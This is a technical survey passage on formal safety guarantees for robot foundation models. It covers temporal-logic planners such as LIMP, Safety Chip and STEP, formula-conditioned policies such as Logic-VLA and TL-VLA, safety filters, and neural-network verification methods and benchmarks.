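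## Connecting the formula to the scene and planning from it

Once the user has confirmed a formula, a program has to ground its symbols in the scene and plan motion that satisfies it. In one common design, the foundation model writes the formula and recognises the objects, and a conventional planner produces the motion. As in classical planning, the route satisfies the formula on the map the planner was given, and roboticists call such a plan correct by construction.

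Older systems needed someone to locate the objects in advance. The drone planner in *Data-Efficient Learning of Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translators* (2023) could fly to "the red room" only if its map already linked that symbol to a region. LIMP, the system Quartey, Rosen and colleagues (2024) present in *Verifiably Following Complex Robot Instructions with Foundation Models*, instead locates objects only once an instruction mentions them.

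### From phrases to places

The robot first drives around with a camera that records colour and depth. It saves the pictures and builds a geometric map, which contains shapes but no object names. A user then tells it to "bring the green plush toy to the whiteboard in front of it" and to watch out for another robot that is also in front of the toy.

GPT-4 translates the instruction in two stages. It first writes an ordinary LTL formula, guided by example translations of similar sentences. It then rewrites the formula in terms of three things the robot can do (be near an object, pick it up, release it) and attaches a description to each object. The result is

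F(A ∧ F(B ∧ F(C ∧ ¬D ∧ F E))),

where the letters stand for:

- A: near the green plush toy
- B: toy picked up
- C: near the whiteboard that is in front of the toy
- D: near the robot that is in front of the toy
- E: toy released at that whiteboard

Descriptions can nest, as in "the yellow cabinet above the fridge that is next to the stove". Before planning, LIMP can show the user the list of objects and an English version of each subgoal. A fixed program writes the English, so a second language model can't introduce errors. If the user objects, GPT-4 tries again with the correction.

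In the next step, grounding, a vision model called OWL-ViT searches the saved pictures for every toy, whiteboard and robot and draws a box around each. A second model, SAM, picks out each object's exact pixels, and the depth at the centre pixel gives the object's 3D position. If there are three whiteboards, LIMP compares each with the toy and keeps those in front of it. LIMP has eight such spatial relations: between, above, below, left of, right of, next to, in front of and behind.

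LIMP's definitions of spatial relations are crude. One object is "in front of" another if its x-coordinate is smaller by more than a set threshold. The x-axis is the map's, so the result doesn't depend on where the speaker is standing or which way the toy is facing. A user on the far side of the room who refers to the whiteboard in front of the toy may well mean one that LIMP classifies as behind it. LIMP's 3D view shows the objects it has located, so the user can notice such a mistake, but LIMP provides no way to correct it.

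### From the automaton to a route

LIMP compiles the formula into a finite automaton and chooses a path through it to an accepting state. Each step along that path requires the robot either to use a skill, such as picking something up, or to move to a new location. To plan a movement, LIMP builds a temporary map. It surrounds each relevant object with a ball of points, whose radius defines "near", and works out how the automaton's state would change if the robot were at each point. A point gets the value 1 if the automaton would enter the intended next state, −1 if it would enter an unwanted one, and 0 if nothing relevant would change. For a wheeled robot, LIMP flattens this map into a floor plan and treats the −1 areas as obstacles. A path planner then searches for a route to the goal area. If there is none, LIMP backtracks and tries another path through the automaton.

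The planner cannot cross an area that the formula forbids, just as it cannot cross a wall. But the plush-toy formula is weaker than the instruction. ¬D appears next to C, so it only has to hold when the robot arrives at the whiteboard, and a run that brushes past the other robot on the way still satisfies the formula. Forbidding this throughout the drive requires an "until" operator, as in ¬D U (C ∧ ¬D). The maps that Quartey and colleagues show contain avoidance regions, so their program presumably treats a negated object as an area to avoid along the whole route. If so, a programming convention, not the formula, protects the other robot, and a different planner could satisfy the same formula with a route right past that robot.

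Nested "eventually" operators also allow more than one order of visits. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes LIMP, gives the example F(kitchen ∧ F fridge), which requires a visit to the fridge during or after a visit to the kitchen. The robot may still go to the fridge first, as long as it returns there afterwards. Quartey describes a plan's correctness as relative to its specification, its grounding and its model of the robot's actions. If OWL-ViT mistakes a cupboard for a whiteboard, LIMP can therefore produce a plan that is correct in this sense but takes the toy to the cupboard.

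### Results on 150 instructions

Quartey and colleagues tested LIMP on 150 instructions in five real environments and compared it with two planners that don't use temporal logic. In NLMap-SayCan, a language model picks a sequence of skills, and in Code-as-Policies it writes a program that calls the robot's functions. Both planners used the same GPT-4 model as LIMP and had access to LIMP's object descriptions, grounding and path planner, which makes the comparison unusually fair. The table gives the share of instructions for which each system produced a plan that met all the requirements without user corrections.

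| Type of instruction | Number | LIMP | NLMap-SayCan | Code-as-Policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed object descriptions | 24 | 79% | 75% | 46% |
| Complex language | 25 | 76% | 96% | 68% |
| Simple phrasing | 25 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Complex requirements on order | 37 | 65% | 35% | 38% |
| Order combined with spatial descriptions | 39 | 79% | 38% | 38% |

Weighted by the number of instructions, the success rates average about 79% for LIMP, 63% for NLMap-SayCan and 55% for Code-as-Policies. LIMP's advantage is mostly in the last two rows. The language-model planners usually listed sensible subgoals but had trouble with requirements such as avoiding one object while approaching another. When GPT-4 skipped the first translation stage, LIMP's success rate was 62% in both rows, still well above the alternatives.

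LIMP did worse than NLMap-SayCan on instructions with complex language. In one, a speaker who likes fruit asks for "something I would like" to be put on the yellow sofa. A language model can guess that an apple fits the request, but LIMP's translation procedure isn't designed to infer unnamed objects.

These are success rates for plans. A robot can still drop the toy while carrying out a perfect one.

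### Finite tasks and static scenes

LIMP's planner accepts only co-safe formulas, the kind that a finite run can fulfil. This excludes G ¬bedroom, since no finite run can prove that the robot will never enter the bedroom. The nearest formula it can handle is

¬bedroom U (charger ∧ ¬bedroom),

which keeps the robot out of the bedroom only until it docks. The planner also makes no promise that its route is the shortest.

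A more awkward assumption is that nothing moves between mapping and execution. The robot itself breaks this assumption whenever it carries an object to a new place, which leaves the map out of date. Quartey's thesis addresses this with REALM, which stores the scene as millions of small coloured blobs called 3D Gaussians. When a plan moves an object, REALM moves that object's blobs to the planned destination, fills in the background hidden behind it, and rebuilds the planner's map before the next instruction.

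In the test, the first instruction is to move a blue ball from under a garden table to a spot beside a conifer, and the second is to put the ball on the table. REALM moved 254 of about 6.1 million blobs. An earlier selection rule had assigned 724 blobs to the ball, including bits of the table and the ground, which would have moved with it. For the second instruction, the vision model found the ball 1.9 centimetres from its predicted position and 3.7 metres from the old one. However, the robot's motions were simulated, and an image generator produced the pictures of the scene after the move. The 1.9 centimetres therefore measure how well REALM's map agrees with REALM's own prediction. If a real robot had dropped the ball halfway, the prediction would have been wrong, and only new camera images could have shown the error.

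The thesis also covers learned skills, which raise a similar problem. A planner needs confirmation that a grasp has succeeded before it starts the next step, but most learned policies output only movements. PACTS trains a skill to generate its movements together with the facts they should bring about, such as "door open". In a simulated pushing task, a disturbance closed a door that the robot had just opened. The predicted facts changed, and the planner had the robot reopen it. The user must still supply the list of facts and the rules linking them to skills. Because PACTS predicts each next state before the robot acts, a failed grasp may count as a success until a later camera image corrects the prediction.

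### Keeping the language model as the planner

LIMP handles implicit requests poorly, which is a reason to let a language model keep choosing the actions and use the formula only to rule some out. Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023) built such a system in *Plug in the Safety Chip*. A user states the constraints in English, a language model translates them into LTL, and an expert checks the formulas. The system combines the formulas into one automaton. GPT-4 then proposes actions one at a time. Before the robot carries out each action, the system works out which state the automaton would enter. If the constraints could no longer be satisfied from that state, the system blocks the action and prompts GPT-4 again, explaining what was wrong.

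The check also applies to stopping. In one example, a constraint requires a robot that has been to the hallway to visit a statue later. GPT-4 marks the task as done before the robot has visited the statue, so the program makes GPT-4 continue the task.

Yang and colleagues tested this in VirtualHome, a household simulator, with one to five constraints per task. In the experiment on handling objects, GPT-4 with the constraints in its prompt completed every task but obeyed all the constraints in only 56% of runs. With the safety chip and expert-checked formulas, it completed 98% of tasks and never broke a constraint. When no expert checked the formulas, it completed 88% of tasks and obeyed all the constraints in 94% of runs. A mistranslated constraint can allow a forbidden action or block a harmless one.

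On a real Spot robot with up to ten constraints, the safety chip again completed 98% of tasks without a violation. Prompting alone was safe in 34% of runs, and in none with more than five constraints. But the perfect safety record depends on the set-up. The simulator gave the program the exact position of everything, and for the Spot test Yang and colleagues assumed no translation errors or mechanical failures. Under those conditions, a violation would have meant a bug in the program.

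The automaton encodes the logic of the constraints but not the layout of the house. An action passes if the automaton still has some path to an accepting state, even if no physical route corresponds to that path. If the statue is behind a locked door, the program will still let the robot enter the hallway, which creates an obligation the robot cannot fulfil.

The planner SELP (Wu et al., 2024) first translates the instruction into several candidate formulas and keeps one with the meaning that most of them share. While the language model writes its plan, that formula restricts its choice of next action, much as a grammar restricts the next token in GraFT.

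### STEP and measured requirements

None of these systems directly handles requirements such as "within 20 seconds" or "at least five centimetres from the glass", because LTL has no built-in way to express durations or distances. *STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses signal temporal logic instead. Its system, STEP, uses the formula to steer a conventional controller for a robot arm, whereas the Logic-VLA project trains a policy to follow formulas.

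GPT-5.4 receives the instruction and a camera image and writes one STL formula for the whole task. The formula has to consist of constraints that hold throughout and goals with time windows that follow one another. For putting a bowl in a drawer without coming too close to a glass, it might be

G[0,35] clear ∧ F[0,10] open ∧ F[10,20] grasped ∧ F[20,35] placed,

with times in seconds. A program then splits this into three subtasks, and each one keeps the persistent constraint:

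1. F[0,10] open ∧ G[0,35] clear
2. F[10,20] grasped ∧ G[0,35] clear
3. F[20,35] placed ∧ G[0,35] clear

If "clear" applied only to the first subtask, the arm could knock the glass over while placing the bowl. A fixed table assigns a skill to each goal, so "grasped" selects the picking skill. When the robustness value of a goal reaches zero, STEP moves to the next subtask.

Within a subtask, a path planner first finds a collision-free reference path. A method called model predictive control then follows it. Ten times a second, the controller searches for the best sequence of 16 actions, carries out the first and starts again. In simplified form, it minimises

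distance from the reference path + effort − λρ,

where ρ is the predicted robustness value of the subtask's formula and λ is a weight. The higher the robustness, the lower the total, so the controller will leave the reference path if this gains enough margin.

### Rewarding robustness without enforcing it

The formula is one term among several in this calculation, so the controller can violate it if that improves the other terms enough. Suppose one motion follows the reference path exactly, which adds 0 to its total, but passes two centimetres too close to the glass, so that ρ = −0.02. Another keeps one centimetre more than the required distance, so that ρ = 0.01, but its detour and effort add 0.5. With λ = 10, the totals are 0.2 and 0.4, and the controller picks the first motion, which breaks the constraint. With λ = 50, the totals are 1 and 0, and it picks the second. No fixed weight rules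 out a violation in every situation. LIMP instead treats a forbidden area as an obstacle, so the planner cannot cross it, however much shorter the path would be.

The controller also uses an approximate robustness value. The exact value is the smallest margin over time, which is hard to optimise because the moment with the smallest margin can change abruptly. STEP replaces the minimum with a weighted average that gives small values more weight. This average is never below the true minimum and can be well above it. If a motion meets a distance constraint by three centimetres at 15 of its 16 steps and violates it by one centimetre at the other, the exact value is −1 centimetre. With STEP's setting and distances in metres, the approximation gives about +2.3 centimetres, so the controller would reward a motion that violates the constraint.

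A separate monitor tracks robustness values during execution. If the value for a safety requirement falls below a threshold, or a goal's time window ends before the arm has reached the goal, the monitor calls GPT-5.4 again to revise the plan and sends it the original formula and a log of recent images, positions and robustness values.

This works poorly when the robot is running late. The controller looks sixteen steps ahead at ten steps a second, which is only 1.6 seconds. Suppose the arm has to place the bowl by second 35, but after a clumsy grasp it still has ten seconds of work left at second 27. The controller plans only as far as second 28.6, so the deadline has almost no influence on its choices and it doesn't speed up the arm. The monitor reports the failure at second 35, too late for a new plan to meet the deadline. Torshizi and colleagues acknowledge that STEP can wait when it is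 early but has little ability to catch up when it is late.

Another limit is that GPT-5.4 can build formulas only from a fixed list of predicates, or basic conditions. The fixed list ensures that a program can measure every condition in a formula and that the robot has a skill for achieving every goal. But if the list has no predicate for the tilt of a cup, GPT-5.4 cannot express "don't spill the coffee". It has to omit the requirement or substitute another condition, and the monitor will then report no violation even if the coffee spills. A general predicate for reaching a position covers some unforeseen goals, but a programmer still has to add the predicate and the skill for a new kind of task.

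### What the experiments measured

LIBERO is a standard set of simulated manipulation tasks for robot arms. Torshizi and colleagues added constraints to some of these tasks to create LIBERO-Constrained, which has 49 combinations of a task and one or more constraints. Some constraints are spatial, such as areas to avoid, and others concern order or time. A run counts as a safe success if the robot completes the task and satisfies every constraint. Torshizi and colleagues compared STEP with SmolVLA, a VLA model, and with a version of STEP without STL, in which GPT-5.4 writes the controller's cost function directly.

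| | SmolVLA | Without STL | STEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 35% | 27% | 88% |
| Runs with a violation | 53% | 55% | 20% |
| Safe success, all constraints | 14% | 20% | 80% |
| Safe success, spatial | 22% | 17% | 74% |
| Safe success, order and other logical | 25% | 67% | 100% |
| Safe success, time | 0% | 0% | 73% |
| Safe success, combined | 0% | 0% | 86% |

STEP's 80% corresponds to 39 of 49 runs. Every run without a violation completed the task, so all ten failures were violations. Four of those ten still completed the task, and a check of the outcome alone would have counted them as successes. The sample is small, with only 11 time-constrained combinations, of which STEP passed eight, but the gap between STEP and the version without STL is too wide to put down to chance. That version completed only 27% of tasks, so writing an STL formula seems to have helped with the task itself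 as well as with the constraints.

On LIBERO tasks without added constraints, STEP succeeded in 82% of runs, compared with 97% for the VLA model π0.5 and 87% for SmolVLA. The 15-point gap with π0.5 is a rough estimate of how much success is lost by replacing a strong learned policy with a formula and a conventional controller, although the two systems differ in many other ways. Torshizi and colleagues did not run π0.5 on the constrained tasks, so it is unclear how the best learned policies would perform on them.

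The ranking reversed on LIBERO-PRO, which moves the objects or changes the target of the task. When objects moved, π0.5's success rate fell to 17–38%, depending on the task group, while STEP's was 54–85%. When the target changed, π0.5 succeeded in at most 1% of runs. STEP succeeded in 69% and 89% of runs in two groups but only 16% in the third, probably because changes there, such as from "open" to "turn on", require a different predicate.

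STEP had a considerable advantage in all the LIBERO tests because it read the objects' positions directly from the simulator, whereas a VLA model has to find a displaced bowl in the camera image. On a real robot, perception errors limit every guarantee. Torshizi and colleagues also tested STEP on a real arm with a depth camera. It achieved more safe successes than the version without STL in all four types of task, by up to 45 percentage points.

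The last experiment tested replanning. The instruction was to close a drawer, but a ketchup bottle inside blocked it. The first attempt ran out of time, and the log of robustness values showed that the drawer had stopped moving while still partly open. From this and a new image, GPT-5.4 could infer that the robot had to take the bottle out first. With up to three revisions, STEP closed the drawer in 11 of 20 trials, compared with 4 of 20 without the log. Both versions used STL, so the difference measures the benefit of recording how an attempt failed, not the benefit of STL.

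## Training a policy to follow a formula

LIMP and STEP leave the motion to a conventional planner or controller, which may make them less successful on ordinary tasks. The alternative is to keep a learned policy and train it to respect the requirement. Developers can fix the requirement before training, which builds it into the weights, or they can train the policy to take a formula as an extra input, so that an operator can change the requirement without retraining.

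### Requirements fixed before training

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, fixed the requirement in advance. They defined five kinds of unsafe event for a household robot, such as colliding repeatedly in a tight corner, touching a hot stove or knocking over fragile things next to the target. In simulation, each event costs 1. Training maximises the expected task reward while keeping the expected total cost below a limit. In practice, it minimises

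−(expected reward) + λ · (expected cost),

and raises the weight λ for as long as the cost exceeds the limit. FLaRe, which its developers had trained for task success alone, served as the comparison. Over three types of task, SafeVLA's total cost was 84% lower, and it completed about 3 percentage points more runs.

The limit applies to an average, and SafeVLA's average cost of 1.9 per run when searching for objects could reflect no violations in most runs and a great many in a few. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) counted a run as successful only if it had no violations. By that measure, SafeVLA's success rate on navigation was 59%, compared with the 86.5% that Zhang and colleagues measured for task success alone. *ShieldVLA* also introduced a method that estimates whether the robot can still stay safe from its current state, and trains the policy only to complete the task if it can and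 only to recover if it can't. This raised the rate to 68%. Neither policy can take on a new rule after training, such as a ban on entering the bedroom.

A temporal-logic formula can take the place of the list of unsafe events. Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, use LTLf, a version of LTL for runs that end. They translate the formula into a finite automaton, but training by gradients needs a quantity that changes smoothly, and an automaton jumps from one state to another. Their automaton therefore holds a probability for each of its states. If the policy has a 10% chance of hitting a bomb at each of two steps, the automaton ends with probability 0.81 in "safe so far" and 0.19 in "failed". The training loss is

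α · (−log P) + (1 − α) · (imitation loss),

where P is the estimated probability that a generated run satisfies the formula.

The experiments used a grid world with bombs and goals. Without the logic term, a Decision Transformer hit a bomb in every run. Setting the term's weight, α, to 0.4 or below changed nothing. At 0.6 the model avoided the bombs but never reached a goal, and at 0.8 it satisfied "reach a goal and never touch a bomb" in every run. A Trajectory Transformer improved only from 1.8% to 4.7% on the same formula, and its best α was 0.1. The method needs no model of the robot's surroundings and accepts any LTLf formula, including ones that require the robot to reach a location. But the right weight is hard to guess, and each formula needs its own training run.

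### A network that reads formulas

*Logically Constrained Robotics Transformers for Enhanced Perception-Action Planning* (Kapoor, Vemprala and Kapoor, 2024) made an early attempt to use the formula as an input, feeding STL formulas as text to a transformer that plans routes on a flat map. Satisfaction rates on three formulas were 14%, 41% and 46% for the same kind of network without the text, and 26%, 75% and 71% with it. Satisfaction dropped when a test formula named different regions from those in training, so the network had partly memorised its three formulas.

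Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Logic-VLA*, trained a policy on over a thousand formulas. They started from π0.5, which receives camera images and an instruction, and added an STL formula as a third input. The formula enters as a graph. Take

F[0,20](x ≥ 2) ∧ G[0,40](z ≥ 1),

which requires a drone to get to x = 2 or beyond within 20 steps and to stay at height 1 or above for 40. The top node is ∧. Below it are F and G, and below those the two inequalities. Each node is a short list of numbers that gives its type, its time interval if it has one, and, for an inequality, the measured quantity and the threshold. A small network, whose design comes from the trajectory planner *TeLoGraF* (2025), passes information from each node up to its parent and averages the results into a single vector. Logic-VLA turns this vector into tokens and places them after those for the images and the instruction.

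To make the vector represent the formula's meaning, Wang and colleagues first trained the graph network to predict the robustness value of a given trajectory under a given formula. A second network processed the trajectory and was discarded after this pretraining. Replacing F with G, or a threshold of 2 with 3, changes the correct value, so the vector has to preserve such details. After imitation training alone, policies with a pretrained graph network satisfied 61.7% of the formulas they had trained on, compared with 46.7% for policies whose graph network started from random weights.

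### Imitation, then preference

The training data began as 3,000 simulated drone flights covering six navigation tasks in ten warehouses. The flights were recorded without reference to any formula. A program then generated random formulas and checked which flights satisfied each one. Every match became a demonstration for that formula, which produced 8,886 demonstrations without new recordings. In the first stage of training, the policy imitates these demonstrations, with the formula as part of its input.

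Imitation shows the policy only good examples. The second stage uses 13,494 pairs of flights with the same task, the same warehouse and nearly the same starting point, of which one satisfies the formula and the other breaks it. The aim is to make the policy favour the first. As with π0.7, there is no simple formula for the probability of an action chunk, so Wang and colleagues use the flow-matching loss as a stand-in: the lower the loss on a recorded flight, the more readily the policy would produce it. They compare the current policy with a frozen copy from the end of the first stage. For each flight,

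q = (loss of the frozen copy) − (loss of the current policy),

averaged over several moments of the flight, because the formula concerns the flight as a whole. Training then pushes the difference between q for the satisfying flight and q for the violating one towards a fixed target.

Suppose the frozen copy has a loss of 0.50 on both flights, and the current policy has a loss of 0.45 on the satisfying flight and 0.60 on the violating one. The values of q are 0.05 and −0.10, a difference of 0.15. But a policy with losses of 0.55 and 0.80 would score higher, at 0.25, even though its loss is worse than the frozen copy's on both flights. To prevent this, an extra penalty applies whenever the loss on the satisfying flight rises above the frozen copy's.

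### Results with a simulated quadcopter

Wang and colleagues tested each policy on 560 to 990 flights in each of three settings: formulas from training, familiar structures with new numbers, and new structures. Each cell gives the satisfaction rate, then the success rate on the task given in language.

| Policy | Seen formulas | New numbers | New structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No formula as input | 41.3% / 90.5% | 50.0% / 93.9% | 56.8% / 89.3% |
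| Imitation only | 61.7% / 87.2% | 59.5% / 91.2% | 64.5% / 85.2% |
| Direct maximisation of robustness | 76.2% / 68.5% | 71.1% / 75.9% | 77.5% / 68.6% |
| The same, with double weight | 78.8% / 45.0% | 72.1% / 47.4% | 81.8% / 42.0% |
| Logic-VLA | 82.0% / 89.0% | 74.8% / 92.2% | 82.0% / 87.5% |

Logic-VLA has the highest satisfaction rate in every column and loses at most 1.8 points of task success. The policy in the first row never saw the formulas but satisfied about half of them, so many were easy, and the new structures were the easiest. Compared with this policy, Logic-VLA removed 69% of the violations on seen formulas, 50% with new numbers and 58% on new structures. It therefore generalises, but less well than the two figures of 82% suggest, and the new structures came from only three templates.

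Direct maximisation adds the robustness value to the training objective. It does badly on the task because robustness has no upper limit. If the formula requires a height of at least 1, flying at 3 scores better than flying at 1.5, even if the shelf the drone should visit is at 1.5. With double weight on robustness, the average robustness on seen formulas was 2.33, compared with 0.81 for Logic-VLA, but fewer flights satisfied their formula, because the extra margin went to flights that already satisfied theirs.

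Wang and colleagues also trained a version with the formula written into the prompt as text, using the same two stages. It satisfied 66.5% of the formulas seen in training, while the graph version satisfied 82.0%. On formulas with new numbers, the rates were 70.1% for text and 74.8% for the graph. Operators will mostly write formulas the policy has never seen, and for those the graph's advantage is under five points. Text may be good enough for many purposes, provided the policy has trained on formulas written that way.

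The experiment leaves out some of the difficulty of a real mission. Every formula compares the drone's x, y or z coordinate with a number, and the policy also outputs positions in coordinates, so it never has to locate the bedroom in an image. Wang and colleagues also assume that the instruction and the formula do not conflict. They report formula satisfaction and task success separately. On seen formulas, satisfaction was 82% and task success was 89%, so the share of flights that achieved both could be anywhere from 71% to 82%.

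### Formulas in place of instructions

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Natural-Language Instructions*, remove the instruction altogether. Their policy, TL-VLA, receives only a formula graph, the camera images and the robot's joint positions. The basic conditions name objects, as in

F[0,H](on(cup, tray) ∧ closed(drawer)),

so the policy has to find the cup and the drawer in the images, which Logic-VLA's coordinates did not require.

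CALVIN, a simulated benchmark, tests whether a robot arm can complete five short tasks in a row. When training started from an ordinary vision-language model, a policy that received formulas completed all five in 30.8% of sequences, compared with 48.6% for one that received instructions. Such a model is pretrained on vast amounts of English but no formula graphs. Liu and colleagues therefore pretrained the model on robot data with graphs, partly by matching each graph to a language model's representation of the equivalent instruction, and the formula policy's rate rose to 62.3%. Most of the rise came from the robot data, since pretraining on the same data without these special objectives gave 54.5%. A version of Logic-VLA adapted to this benchmark, which received both an instruction and a formula, reached 54.2%. Because CALVIN presents its five tasks one at a time, it hardly tests whether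 a policy can follow requirements about order.

Liu and colleagues tested TL-VLA on a simulated Panda arm with 128 unfamiliar formulas. Its first attempt satisfied the formula in 18.75% of cases, compared with 4.17% for the policy given instructions. When they generated 256 attempts per formula and counted a success if any one satisfied it, the rate rose to 59.64%. Trained policies can evidently produce a motion that satisfies the formula in many cases where their first attempt fails, and a program that checks candidates against the formula could select that motion. A real robot would need a way to predict the result of each candidate, whereas in this test the simulator supplied fresh images after every eight actions.

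### What training leaves open

Logic-VLA still violates about one formula in five, or one in four when the formulas contain new numbers, and nothing indicates in advance which flights will fail. The 82% of formulas it satisfies is a measured rate, as the first section uses the term.

More training may raise the rate at which a policy satisfies its formula, but it doesn't prove that the policy always will. Cao and Borrelli come closest to such a proof in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026). They alternate ordinary imitation steps with steps that pull each action towards the nearest safe one, and they prove that, under certain conditions, the policy's actions become safe in the limit. The theorem covers only the states in the training set. In a simulated car race where those conditions did not hold, the share of runs with a violation still fell from 15%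 to 1%.

Whether a rate like this is good enough depends on how serious a violation is. If the formula expresses a preference, such as keeping a drone high enough not to bother people, satisfying it in four flights out of five may be fine. If it keeps a robot away from a staircase, the policy needs a safety filter, and the satisfaction rate affects how often the filter must step in. Suppose the filter intervenes only when a flight would otherwise violate its formula, and half of these interventions ruin the mission. On Logic-VLA's seen formulas, the policy without a formula as input would need the filter in 59 of 100 flights and lose about 29 missions, while Logic-VLA would need it in 18 and lose 9. This example is only illustrative, because Wang and colleagues did not test their policy with a filter.

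Interventions can also sharply reduce task success. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) had a real robot arm put a sponge in a basket and close a drawer, with an obstacle in the way. Without a filter, π0.5 hit the obstacle in every run but completed the tasks in 30% and 45% of runs. A filter prevented all collisions, but success fell to 5% on both tasks because the filter pushed the arm into positions that the demonstrations didn't cover, and the policy could not recover. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) describes the same effect with another type of learned policy. The size of the effect varies. A second VLA model, GR00T N1.5, dropped from 70% to 40% on the drawer task and improved slightly on the sponge task.

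Huang and colleagues then replaced 150 demonstrations of the direct route with 150 that took various detours, without any obstacle present. With the filter on, π0.5 succeeded in 65% and 75% of runs after training on these detours, and in 75% and 90% after training on demonstrations of getting around an obstacle. On the sponge task with the filter off, the policy trained on detours avoided the obstacle in 80% of runs and the one trained on obstacle demonstrations in 65%. With unfamiliar obstacles, these rates fell to 50% and 35%.

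## Proving properties of the policy network

After training, it is still unknown which of Logic-VLA's flights will violate their formulas. Neural-network verification addresses this by analysing the network before the robot moves. An engineer specifies a set of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, and a verifier checks whether any of those inputs leads to a forbidden output. The verifier either returns such an input as a counterexample or proves that there is none in the set, even among inputs nobody tested.

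Searching for a counterexample, which Manganaris and colleagues call falsification, is much easier than proving that none exists. Falsification is good at finding bugs, but failing to find a counterexample does not prove that there isn't one.

### Bounds for a tiny network

Suppose a small network decides whether a robot drives forward or turns. One input, d, is the distance in metres to the nearest obstacle ahead. The other, z, lies between −1 and 1 and summarises what a camera model has made of the scene. The network computes two hidden values,

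h₁ = max(0, 5d + z) and h₂ = max(0, z),

and outputs y = h₁ − h₂ − 1.6. The robot drives forward if y is positive and turns otherwise. The property to prove is that the robot never drives forward when an obstacle is within 0.2 metres, whatever the value of z. The input set is therefore d from 0 to 0.2 and z from −1 to 1, and the forbidden outputs are all positive values of y.

The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which passes ranges through the network one layer at a time. Here 5d + z lies between −1 and 2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 2, while h₂ lies between 0 and 1. The largest y these ranges allow is 2 − 0 − 1.6 = 0.4, which is positive, so the method fails to prove the property. But no input produces 0.4, because h₁ reaches 2 only when z is 1, and then h₂ is also 1. The method misses this because it bounds h₁ and h₂ separately.

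Affine bound propagation, best known from a method called CROWN, keeps that connection by bounding each value with a formula in the inputs. When a is between −1 and 2, max(0, a) never rises above the straight line ⅔(a + 1), so h₁ is at most ⅔(5d + z + 1). Similarly, max(0, z) is never below ⅔z. In the difference, z cancels out:

y ≤ ⅔(5d + 1) − 1.6 ≤ ⅔ · 2 − 1.6 ≈ −0.27.

The output is always negative, which proves the property. The true maximum is −0.6, so the bound is loose, but it is good enough.

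When a bound is too loose, the verifier can split the input set and compute a new bound for each piece, a technique called branch and bound. If it splits z into the ranges −1 to 0, 0 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 1, plain intervals give upper bounds of −0.6, −0.1 and −0.1, which also proves the property. In a large network, the number of pieces can double with every round of splitting.

### How hard the problem is

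*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) points out that the verification problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample takes only one run of the network. But no known method always finds a counterexample or rules one out in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set that shows why verifying neural networks is hard. Its networks encode instances of 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of short logical clauses. Each network has an input that violates the property being checked exactly when its 3-SAT instance has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every such network would solve every 3-SAT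 instance quickly.

It doesn't follow that verification must take exponential time. That claim depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted in October 2026. According to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, these algorithms solve a 3-SAT puzzle with n variables in time

2^O(n log log n / √log n),

where the exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. An older and weaker conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, is still plausible. It implies that no algorithm can bring the exponent down to a lower power of n, such as n^0.99.

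None of this speeds up a verifier in practice. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) calculates that, for puzzles with as many clauses as variables, even an improved version of Anthropic's algorithm overtakes the best earlier ones only at about 2^420 clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

### What verifiers can handle now

At VNN-COMP, an annual competition, verifiers run on cloud machines of equal cost with a time limit for each problem. The 2026 main track had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines affine bounds with branch and bound. It solved 94% of the problems, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

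These are impressive results, but on networks very unlike a VLA model.

| Network | Parameters | Typical property |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Correct turn advice over ranges of five measurements |
| Two vision transformers | 68,000 and 76,000 | Same label if every colour value shifts by up to 1/255 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | Same label after small changes to one or more pixels |
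| π0.7, a VLA model | about 5 billion | Not in the competition |

Transformers matter most because VLA models consist largely of them. The two transformers in the table have only two or three layers, and their developers replaced one standard component to make them easier to verify. They classify about 60% of small images correctly. π0.7 has roughly 65,000 times as many parameters as the larger of the two. VGG16 is much bigger than either transformer, but the competition had only 18 problems for it, some of which changed a single pixel.

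*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports checks on GPT-2, a transformer language model with 124 million parameters, in very small neighbourhoods around individual inputs. The method multiplies its estimate of the possible error by a safety factor. A factor of 2 left no false certificates in 450 tests, which is good evidence that the factor is large enough, but not a proof. At one neighbourhood size, raising the factor from 1.5 to 2 reduced the share of inputs certified from 54% to 40%.

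Verifiers also have bugs. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, yet Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner.

Even a correct proof may apply to a different program from the one on the robot. Developers usually export a network to another file format before verifying it, and the exported version can leave out branches of the program or treat the edges of an image differently (George, Cruden and colleagues, *TORCHLEAN*, 2026). Most proofs also assume exact arithmetic, whereas a robot's computer rounds every result. In 2020, Jia and Rinard exploited such rounding errors to refute claims of robustness. TorchLean reduces the risk of a mismatch by using one definition of the network both to run it and to verify it, inside a language that checks proofs. Its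 guarantees still depend on the correctness of the graphics-card code used for fast calculations.

### The set of images that show a person

Even if a verifier could handle five billion parameters, an engineer would still have to specify which inputs to consider. An engineer can express "an obstacle within 0.2 metres" as a range for one number, but nobody can write down the set of all images that show "a person in the way".

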